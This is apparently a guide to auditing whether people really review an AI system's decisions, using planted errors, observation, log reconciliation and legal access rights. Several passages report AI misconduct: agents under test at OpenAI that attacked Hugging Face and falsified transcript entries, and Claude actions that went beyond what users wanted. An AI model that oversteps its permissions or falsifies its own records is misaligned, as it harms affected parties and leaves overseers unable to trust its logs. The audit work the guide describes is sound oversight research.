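The agency's auditor can model her planted errors on the 40 real ones from the re-review. If the system often counted a loan from a relative as income, for example, some planted claims should contain that mistake. She should also include kinds of errors the system hasn't made. Ghanem proposes comparing how often reviewers miss a system's own errors with how often they miss errors planted independently of it. If they miss the system's own errors more often, reviewers and the system tend to fail on the same cases, and a test with only independent errors would overstate how many of the system's errors reviewers catch.

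The reviewers, their managers and the AI system should not know which claims are planted. If the system knew, it could mark those claims or write more careful summaries for them. Someone independent of all three should prepare the claims and insert the wrong recommendation after the system has finished with the file. The workflow software or the auditor's own tool should record the reviewer's response. Staff should know that test claims will appear at some point in the year, as airport screeners do. This may make them more careful than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

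A small set of planted errors also becomes a weaker test as reviewers grow familiar with it. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected images improved over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones once the average detection rate approaches 90%.

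The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where testing affects no individual and does not harm the operators' performance. The agency can copy closed claims, change the names and numbers, and have its payment and mailing systems block any payments or letters the copies generate. Altering the recommendation on a live claim would be more realistic, but if the block failed, a tenant could lose her rent money because of a test.

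### How many planted errors the auditor needs

A modest number of planted errors is enough to estimate the team's overall catch rate. The invented agency's auditor plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch nine, or 15%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26%. She would need to plant roughly 200 to narrow the margin to about five percentage points either way. The 8% to 26% interval is calculated as if the 60 responses were independent, so it should be somewhat wider if a few careful people made most of the catches.

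The auditor can check this result against the override rate. If reviewers caught 15% of the month's 7,200 errors, they corrected about 1,080 of them. The other 720 overrides must have changed correct outputs, which is plausible because they amount to just under 1% of the correct outputs. If the reviewers had caught half of the planted errors, the same calculation would give 3,600 corrections, twice the number of overrides in the log. The auditor would then have to suspect that the planted errors were too easy to catch, or that the test had made the reviewers more careful than usual.

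She should give the same 60 claims, without the recommendations, to experienced caseworkers who have plenty of time. If they also find only a few of the errors, the errors are too obscure, and the 15% figure is weak evidence about the reviewers' attention. If they find most of them, the problem is in how the agency's reviewers work. Ghanem and the EDPS recommend testing people without the system at regular intervals, partly because staff who always have a recommendation may lose the ability to work without one.

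Judging individual reviewers takes far more planted errors than the two per person in the agency's test. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. For results that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If the agency needed 214 claims per caseworker, it would have to plant 6,420, and reviewing them at four minutes each would take 14% of the team's monthly review time. The agency should use its 60 results to judge the review process, not individual caseworkers.

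### What tests of people approving AI actions have found

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind in August 2026. It recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

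Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated approval makes people less attentive. But Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show each tester the command, so those who had already reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a deleted file had no consequences for them. A developer whose own project was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent replication would be valuable. Even so, the 13.6% figure could be considerably too low and these reviewers would still not be a strong safeguard.

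People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The numbers are small, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well. If the same holds at the agency, caseworkers will be worst at catching the errors the system misses.

The classifier's record also shows why results on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside a project, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

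Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action caught about 60% of the seven. They had only 18 decisions to make, presented in plain language, and had just practised on examples of each kind of consequence.

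How often reviewers catch errors probably depends heavily on how common the errors are. Buser and colleagues cite several studies in which people were less likely to detect rarer targets. In Yan's experiment more than a third of the actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers encountered one planted command in a whole session. An auditor who fills a test queue with errors will therefore overestimate how often reviewers catch them in normal work. Planting 60 claims among 90,000, however, hardly changes the share of errors that the agency's reviewers encounter.

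How often reviewers catch errors also depends on what they are shown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless alone. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said must not leave the company. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 24.2% when they saw the exact details of the request, the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of their combined effect.

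Most of that improvement came from showing more information. Volunteers who saw the exact details of the request approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the instructions and the history approved 32.5%. The further gain from organising the same facts around their effect could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. With the fuller screen, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%.

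That last change would matter more at the agency's error rate of 8% than it does when half the requests are unsafe. If the volunteers' rates applied at the agency, the fuller screen would catch about 2.5 more errors in every 100 outputs and wrongly reject about 5.4 more correct ones. Reviewers would presumably be less suspicious if they met fewer bad cases, so the actual increase in wrong rejections should be smaller. But an auditor who measures only the catch rate won't see this increase. She can estimate *f* from the re-review sample by counting how many of the 460 correct outputs reviewers had overridden.

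### When reviewers resist a wrong score

Not all the evidence points to inattention. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-welfare hotline a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. A technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The fault had the effect of a planted-error test on real calls about children, which would have been unethical to run deliberately.

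*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that would not have had the label under the correct score. They overrode the other 43% of wrong labels, even though this required asking a supervisor.

The same staff declined 34% of all mandatory labels, so much of that 43% comes from a general willingness to disagree. A reviewer who overrode 43% of outputs at random would also "catch" 43% of the errors. The catch rate has to be compared with the rate at which reviewers override correct outputs, and here the gap was fairly small.

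Scores that were too low give stronger evidence. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the investigated calls in the first group for services, but only 15% in the second. The hotline staff had evidently noticed something the displayed score did not reflect.

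De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct values for the miscalculated inputs. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software displayed the score with no explanation. The researchers suspect that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from looking at the original records. A caseworker at the invented agency who reads only the AI system's summary is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

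The study was retrospective, so it could not separate these causes. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the score the software should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. An auditor would have trouble running a blind re-review in such a setting, because experts may predict a child's future no better than the system does. Blind re-review is better suited to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a claimant's income was below a legal limit in March.

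### What appeals can add

Appeals provide cases that neither the agency nor its AI system selected. If a tribunal overturns a refusal that a caseworker had confirmed, and the mistake was visible in the file at the time, the caseworker missed an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of missed errors, and the tribunal's records come from outside the agency.

The share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable estimate of *p*, though, because few people may appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients, and those who do may have unusually strong cases or unusually good help. Nobody appeals because the agency paid too much, so appeals miss those errors. A claimant may also win by submitting a new document, in which case the reviewer may have decided correctly on the evidence available at the time. The auditor therefore has to read the tribunal's reasons, not just count the outcomes.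 Appeals also take months, so she will learn little from them about last month's reviews.

Comparing the decisions that staff reviewed with the 10,000 that they didn't is a fair test only if the agency chose at random which claims to review, at least for a small share of them. If review works, appeals against the reviewed decisions should then succeed less often. Without random selection, the routing rule may send the harder claims to caseworkers, and reviewed decisions could be overturned on appeal more often even if the reviewers were excellent.

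Appeals are most useful for finding kinds of error that the other tests would miss. If the system never asked for a document that would have helped the claimant, a caseworker who re-reviews the file may not notice that it is missing, but the claimant knows she had it. The auditor can add such mistakes to her next set of planted errors.

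## Observing reviewers at work

The results from the 60 planted errors suggest that the invented agency's reviewers fail to correct most of the AI system's mistakes, but they don't show why. Some caseworkers may never open the claimant's documents. Others may read them too quickly, or notice the mistake and decide that an override isn't worth the trouble. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, but they all leave the same log entry, so the auditor has to watch people work to tell them apart.

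### What an observer can see

The document store's access log shows that a caseworker opened a bank statement, but an observer beside her can see whether she scrolled to the right month or left the statement unread in a second window. An override log contains only completed overrides. The observer also sees the ones caseworkers abandoned, perhaps because the form required a supervisor's signature, and hears what colleagues say to someone who often disagrees with the system.

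The observer may also be able to tell whether a caseworker decides on an outcome before seeing the recommendation. The agency's software shows the recommendation on the first screen, so a caseworker could avoid it only through a deliberate habit, such as opening the documents from another menu.

Some workarounds make other records misleading. If files load slowly, caseworkers may open all of the day's documents in the morning and leave them open in the background. They don't mean to deceive anyone, but the document store will then show an opened file for every claim, whether or not anyone read it.

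For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) filmed workshops in which 12 people with grading experience checked the marks an AI system had given to student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but found this unworkable. They then favoured checking a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks. Some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One participant, who had looked for undeserved points, felt bad about taking them away from students. A caseworker might feel the same about an error in a claimant's favour and leave it uncorrected.

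The participants were students and researchers in a workshop, with no daily target and no real grades at stake. Still, a log that marked all 82 answers "reviewed" would not show how they chose which ones to check.

### Surgical checklists on record and on video

Operating theatres provide some of the best evidence of how far a record of a check can differ from the check itself. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires staff to confirm details such as the patient's identity aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves.

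Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, scored video and sound recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital and compared the results with the electronic medical records, where a nurse had ticked off the checklist's 28 items. On average, the medical records showed 89% of the items as complete, and the video showed 47%. The medical records showed that the team had introduced themselves in 43 operations, but the researchers heard this in only three. The final stage of the checklist was missing from nine operations on video and from three in the medical records.

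Much of this gap arose because the researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood), but they mentioned each check in only one operation, so the other 44 counted as failures. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. The strict definition is defensible because the checklist is partly meant to make the team talk to each other, but the 47% does not mean that staff skipped half of their safety checks. The medical records also left out some checks that staff had done. Staff verified the patient's identity before anaesthesia in all 45 operations, but the nurse ticked this item in only 39.

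Other hospitals have had similar problems. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit in Adelaide in which observers found 3.5% compliance, which rose to 63% after five rounds of improvements. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not.

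People made all of these records, so a large gap can arise even when no AI system writes the log. The size of the gap doesn't carry over to a benefits agency, because a surgical team has to speak, while a caseworker reads alone in silence. Silent reading also makes the problem of definitions worse for the agency's auditor, who will record some careful reviews as careless if she counts only what she can see or hear.

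### How people change when someone watches

People usually behave better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the *Hawthorne effect*. Hospitals have measured it many times for hand hygiene, because they routinely send auditors to count how often staff clean their hands when they should.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in a Taiwanese hospital that used 38 visible observers and 93 hidden ones, mostly medical students on placement. The students memorised what they saw in a short code and wrote it down later. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands in 78% of the visibly observed cases and 55% of the secretly observed ones. Both groups had nearly the same training, though most of the visible observers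 were nurses. Some of the gap could come from differences in how the two groups judged what they saw.

A São Paulo study, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022), avoided that problem by using the same infrared cameras and electronic dispensers throughout, in two intensive-care rooms. The system measured 70.6% compliance while a human observer was present and 40.3% when nobody was observing. The observers were doctors in uniform who did not reveal that they were auditing hand hygiene, so an extra colleague in the room may be enough to change behaviour. But they stayed for at most 15 minutes a day while the system ran around the clock, so differences in workload may explain part of the gap. The paper also cites a 2009 project in which American hospitals reported 85% compliance from direct observation, while more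 accurate methods gave 48%.

The effect can also distort comparisons between groups. In the Taiwanese study, nurses' compliance fell from 84% with visible observers to 54% with hidden ones, and doctors' fell from 68% to 57%. A hospital that relied on visible observers would have concluded that its nurses complied more than its doctors, although the doctors complied slightly more when the observers were hidden. The agency's auditor should therefore not rank teams or offices by how they behave when they know she is watching.

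The choice of observer also matters. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) report that a trained student observing staff in a German intensive-care unit recorded 70% compliance. A well-known hygiene specialist had measured between 80% and 85% in the same unit over the years. Wireless dispensers recorded less use on days without an observer, and use fell back to its usual level as soon as the observer left. The researchers estimate from this difference that the true rate was 53%. However, their published averages fall by a third, from 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer to 2.6 without, which would put the true rate nearer 47%.

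Hiding the observer rarely works for long. In the interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control specialist described a nurse who hurried into a room to warn her colleagues that auditors had arrived. Student observers at another hospital went unrecognised for about a month. An unfamiliar person in an office of 30 caseworkers would be noticed sooner, and secret surveillance would give the staff good reason to distrust the audit.

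The size of the effect may well differ for caseworkers, because a review takes minutes and a hand rub takes seconds. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a research review, links the effect to frequent opportunities, low compliance beforehand and an act that is easy to perform. All three apply to opening a file, which takes a few clicks and comes up about 150 times a day for each of the agency's reviewers. Reading carefully is harder to do on demand. In the German unit, watched staff used the dispensers more often but took hardly any more sanitizer each time. Watched caseworkers might likewise open more files without reading them any more carefully.

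### Planning the sessions

The auditor can keep the effect small by choosing an observer whom staff don't associate with discipline, and by keeping sessions short. She also needs a record that covers both watched and unwatched work, so that she can estimate how much the observer changed. The procedure is:

1. List every reviewer's shifts for the coming weeks, including overtime and days at home, and draw the sessions at random. Managers should not choose, because they would probably offer their best people.
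2. Tell staff what the observer will record and that sessions will take place at some point in the next few months. Keep the exact times from the reviewers, their managers and the AI system.
3. Write a coding sheet that defines each act, and test it on practice claims before the first session.
4. Watch a fixed number of consecutive claims in each session, without helping or commenting. Note the claim number and the time of each decision.
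5. Have a second observer code some of the same claims independently.
6. Match every observed claim to its log entry, and every log entry from the session to an observed claim.
7. Interview the caseworkers soon afterwards, away from their managers.

In the invented agency, the observer watches ten claim reviews in each of 20 sessions, or 200 in total. At the agency's usual pace of two minutes per claim, each session takes about 20 minutes. The observer can watch reviewers who work at home through a shared screen, although this won't show whether they are looking at it.

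Møller and colleagues recorded an operation only if the staff and the patient had consented in writing. The auditor should also let caseworkers refuse, and report how many did, since those who refuse may work differently from those who agree.

Observers will agree more easily on whether a document was open than on whether a review was thorough. Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, rated compliance on a four-point scale, which can capture partial compliance but leaves more to the observer's judgment. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), a study of 294 British operations, instead divided the quality of the pre-incision check into three parts: whether the team communicated all the information, whether everyone was present and whether everyone participated actively. The agency's coding sheet follows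 the second approach.

| Act | Code "yes" if | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the evidence | One of the claimant's own documents is on the screen before the decision | Counting the AI system's summary as a document |
| Read the evidence | The caseworker goes to the passage or figure on which the decision depends | Assuming that she read whatever was open |
| Formed a view first | She states or writes down an outcome before she sees the recommendation | Counting a remark she makes after seeing it |
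| Tried to disagree | She starts an override, or asks someone about one | Counting only overrides that she completes |
| Used a workaround | She departs from the written procedure (describe how) | Treating it as misconduct |

Observers also need a "could not tell" code for each act. Without it, they would have to mark a silent check as missing, as the researchers in Copenhagen did with the anaesthesia machine.

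**Agreement between observers.** Two observers can agree often by chance alone. If each codes "yes" for 95% of claims at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers code the same 60 claims, each finds an opened file in 33 of them (55%), and they agree on 54 claims (90%). Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, so kappa is 0.395 ÷ 0.495, or about 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Casaroto and colleagues' observers reached a kappa of 0.97 on 189 opportunities for hand hygiene, which is simpler to judge than reading.

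The observers should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences. In Copenhagen, the researchers settled disagreements by discussion, which probably improved the final scores, but readers can't tell how often two observers would differ. Practice helps too. In Taiwan, observers had to code five filmed scenes with at least 80% accuracy before they could start. The agency's auditor could do the same with screen recordings of dummy claims.

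**Matching claims to the log.** The auditor should reconcile the observer's notes with the log, as she did with the letters and payments. If the log contains a review that the observer didn't see the caseworker make, something else may be using the caseworker's account. The comparison also shows how the log records claims that the caseworker returned to the queue or abandoned halfway.

### Watched and unwatched claims at the agency

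In the invented agency, reviewers open the claimant's file in 110 of the 200 observed cases, or 55%. The log lists all 200 as "reviewed", but under the agency's own policy, the 90 cases where the file was not opened do not count as substantive reviews.

The 90 claims where the caseworker didn't open the file are stronger evidence than the 110 where she did. A caseworker may open a file only because she is being watched, but if she confirms a refusal without opening the file even while being watched, she probably considers this normal. The 55% figure is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often reviewers open files.

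In weeks without observers, the document store shows an opened file for 48% of reviewed claims, compared with 55% in the observed sessions. The difference is in the direction expected from the hospital studies, but it could be due to chance. If the 200 observed claims were independent, the 95% interval around 55% would run from 48% to 62%. The true interval is wider because each session's ten claims came from one caseworker. If every caseworker opened either all of her files or none, the 200 claims would be no more informative than 20.

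The 48% is still the better figure for ordinary work, because it covers far more claims and nobody was watching. Before relying on that figure, the auditor should look up the 200 watched claims in the document store. If the store shows about 110 opened files, it is counting the same thing as the observer. If it shows far fewer, the software may be displaying saved copies without recording them, and the 48% is too low. If it shows far more, caseworkers may be opening files in bulk, or another program may be opening them.

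The 48% figure also fits the agency's staffing better. The staff had time for at most 45,000 substantive reviews that month. Of the 90,000 logged reviews, 48% would mean about 43,200 opened files, while 55% would mean 49,500, though reviewers may have only glanced at some of them.

### Asking people about what the observer saw

An observer can see that a caseworker abandoned an override, but may have to ask why. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) combined observation with interviews at a child-welfare agency. The researchers first sat in on meetings and noted when someone liked or disliked an algorithm, or complained that it was being misused. They then interviewed 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors and programme directors, and asked them to expand on what had happened in the meetings.

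The agency's observer can ask the caseworker about specific claims in the same way, such as why she opened the payslip for one claim and not for the next, or what she would have had to do to change the outcome. To learn what happens to people who disagree, he should ask her to describe the last time she disagreed, who heard about it and how much longer the claim took. He can then look for that override in the log. "Do you feel free to disagree?" is too easy to answer with a yes. He should interview supervisors separately, since they may not know that caseworkers take a routine query as criticism.

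Interviews can also identify the evidence people rely on. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the child-welfare hotline staff who resisted miscalculated risk scores had hundreds of data items available, and that using them all systematically was hard. An interviewer could have asked the staff which items made them doubt a score.

General questions about how careful people are produce unreliable answers, partly because people can be careful about one task but not another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking at it closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers,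 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that a training session on automation bias will fix the agency's reviews, though it doesn't establish that awareness makes people careless. The survey did not use a representative sample, and because the developers were describing their own habits, some probably understated how often they approved actions without reading them.

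*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Participants said that their scrutiny depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. The researchers warn against reading repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed AI-written code differently from how they said they would.

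If a caseworker's account conflicts with the coding sheet, the auditor should rely on the sheet for what the caseworker did and on the interview for her reasons. She may say that she always checks the bank statements, when the observer saw her skip them on six of ten claims. The auditor should show her those six claims, because she may have had a good reason, such as a phone call with the claimant that morning. The auditor should publish the reasons only in general terms, because in a team of 30 a manager could recognise a caseworker from a single quoted sentence.

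## Getting access from outside the organisation

So far, the invented agency has given its auditor everything she asked for. Most outsiders get far less. A journalist may have only the annual report, and a regulator only the files the agency chose to send.

### Five levels of access

The table ranks the kinds of access an outsider might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Access | Checks it allows | What stays out of reach |
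|---|---|---|
| Published statistics only | Comparing definitions and totals; a rough capacity check if staff numbers are public | Whether any particular review took place |
| Extracts chosen by the operator | Reading individual cases closely and looking for contradictions in them | How common any problem is |
| Direct reading of the whole log | Recounting the rate, drawing a random sample, looking for batches and implausibly fast reviews | Decisions missing from the log, and false entries that look normal |
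| Records held by third parties | Reconciliation; checking that the named reviewer was at work and opened the file | Whether she read what she opened |
| Permission to observe staff and plant errors | Measuring how often reviewers use the evidence and catch mistakes | How they worked in past months |

Payroll records, badge logs and the document store's access log are usually inside the agency, but they belong in the fourth row if neither the AI system nor the team under audit can change them.

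Even weak access can cast serious doubt on a reported review rate. Suppose an outsider knows only that the invented agency has 30 reviewers and logged 90,000 reviews in 20 working days. If all 30 spent eight hours a day only reviewing claims, they had 288,000 minutes, or 3.2 minutes per review. If timings from a similar office show that a competent review takes at least four minutes, the agency can have completed at most 72,000 competent reviews, or 72% of its logged decisions. Where freedom of information law covers the agency, requesting its staff numbers and daily targets may be enough to make this check.

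An auditor who had only the log would confirm the agency's 90%, even if she read all of it. With the published total and the outside records, she could discover the 4,000 extra decisions without opening the log, though she would need it to find out which ones they were.

### How an extract can spoil a sound sample

The auditor drew 400 of the 90,000 logged reviews at random and found that 40 were not done by a person on duty. Suppose instead that the invented agency had prepared the list she sampled from. An employee exports all "reviews completed by staff", but the query leaves out 9,000 claims that an overnight job had closed under caseworkers' names. The auditor draws 400 of the remaining 81,000 reviews and finds no failures.

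With no failures in 400, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reviews on the list are false. But 10% of the reviews in the full log are false, and a random sample of 400 from that log would have had less than one chance in a billion billion of containing no failures. Sampling at random protected her against an unlucky draw, but it could not correct for false reviews that the export query had left off the list.

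A bigger sample from the same shortened list would not have helped. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Here, 10% would be 8,100 reviews, but they would all come from that list. The employee may have meant no harm, since "completed by staff" is a natural way to describe what the auditor wanted.

Independent records can have the same weakness. In Zhao's email case, the firm's own identity and IT teams export the authorization server's and the mail gateway's logs for the auditor. An auditor can take several precautions:

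1. Ask for the number of entries first and compare it with the published figure. A list of 81,000 can't be the basis of a claim about 90,000 reviews.
2. Have the agency send a hash of the complete log before anyone knows which entries she will pick. A matching count isn't enough, because replacing a bad entry with a good one leaves the total unchanged.
3. Draw the sample herself, using random numbers that the agency could not have predicted.
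4. Collect the supporting files the same day, so that nobody has time to tidy them.
5. Treat a file that the agency can't produce as unresolved. She should not accept another in its place.
6. Trace some of the postal contractor's letters back to the log as well.

### What METR received from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access they received.

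METR was studying AI agents, not human reviewers, but it faced the same difficulty as the agency's auditor. The records came from OpenAI, the company under investigation, and the AI agents had written much of them. One dataset contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to each other, and the other contained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

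OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find agents that took part, but it couldn't show how typical they were. METR asked how OpenAI had built the datasets and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited METR back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

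METR then tested the coverage by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, because many transcripts had small gaps. The agency's auditor does much the same when she traces letters back to the log, but in METR's case OpenAI supplied both records, so the test could have missed an omission that affected both.

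METR could not settle some questions. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't, but it could not confirm this. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had gained access that could have let them edit or delete entries, though METR thought significant changes unlikely. METR also could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. There was too much material to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes.

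The terms limited the investigation further. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. None of the seven agreed questions was about whether people had been supervising the agents. Citing METR's report as evidence of human oversight at OpenAI would therefore be a misuse of it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. However, METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. An auditor should insist on the right to make or withhold such a statement.

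### Who can demand review records

The EU AI Act's logging rules won't necessarily produce a record of human review. *Article 12*, the Act's record-keeping provision as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, must log who verified the results. A benefits system could probably comply without naming any caseworkers in its logs.

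datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 19 obliges providers, which develop AI systems, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains a similar duty for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Neither duty covers the badge logs, rosters or postal records that an auditor would need to test the AI system's logs.

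Six months is also too short to check an annual figure. If the invented agency kept its log for the minimum period and published last year's review rate on 31 March, the entries for the first nine months of that year could already be gone.

Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain these logs from a provider if the authority gives reasons. The authority must keep them confidential, and the provider need only hand over logs it controls (Future of Life Institute's *Article 21*). Deployers have a vaguer duty to cooperate with authorities. If the benefits agency bought its system, it is a deployer, so the clearest right of access may apply to a company that has never held the caseworkers' records.

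The best route to human review records is probably Article 26's requirement that deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart is not enough to prove this. It lists better evidence, including the reviewer's name and authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An authority could reasonably ask for such records, but Article 26 does not list them. None of these provisions gives researchers or journalists a right to see anything.

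Authorities can't use these high-risk rules yet either. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and the oversight duty to December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include decisions about public benefits, and to August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this was because technical standards and the bodies that assess products were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change. An organisation can therefore truthfully state that the Act applies to it while its logging duties are still a year away. The same regulation gave the EU's AI Office new powers to demand information and impose fines, but these apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, not to agencies that use AI to decide claims.

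**Data protection regulators** have stronger powers, which they can use now. Article 58 of the GDPR allows them to order an organisation to provide information, carry out data protection audits, and obtain the personal data and other information they need for their tasks. They can also enter premises, subject to procedural law. They can use these powers to examine the agency's review log, the document store's access records and the instructions given to caseworkers, because these bear on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decisions.

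A regulator still has to decide that the case is worth its time, and the result may come years after the decisions, as it did for Uber's drivers. The regulator also doesn't have to calculate a review rate. It may find a violation from a few dozen files and stop there. Claimants can request information about their own cases, but this doesn't entitle them to the whole log.

**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028 at the earliest. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a benefits agency or most companies that use AI. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

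The Act does not mention human review records. But each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the auditor checks that compliance. If a developer promised in its framework that people would approve certain actions by AI agents, the auditor would presumably need the approval records. The Act also forbids materially false statements about how a developer implements its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false review rate could fall under that rule.

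The public and the state will see less than the auditor. Developers may redact the audit report before they publish it or send it to the authorities, but they must describe and justify the redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. In July 2026, the firm described the Act as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit.

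**Voluntary commitments.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press and other outlets report that it is voluntary. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reports that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Neither the accord nor the appointment gives outsiders a legal right to review records. An auditor's access to them will depend on what each company counts as an internal control.

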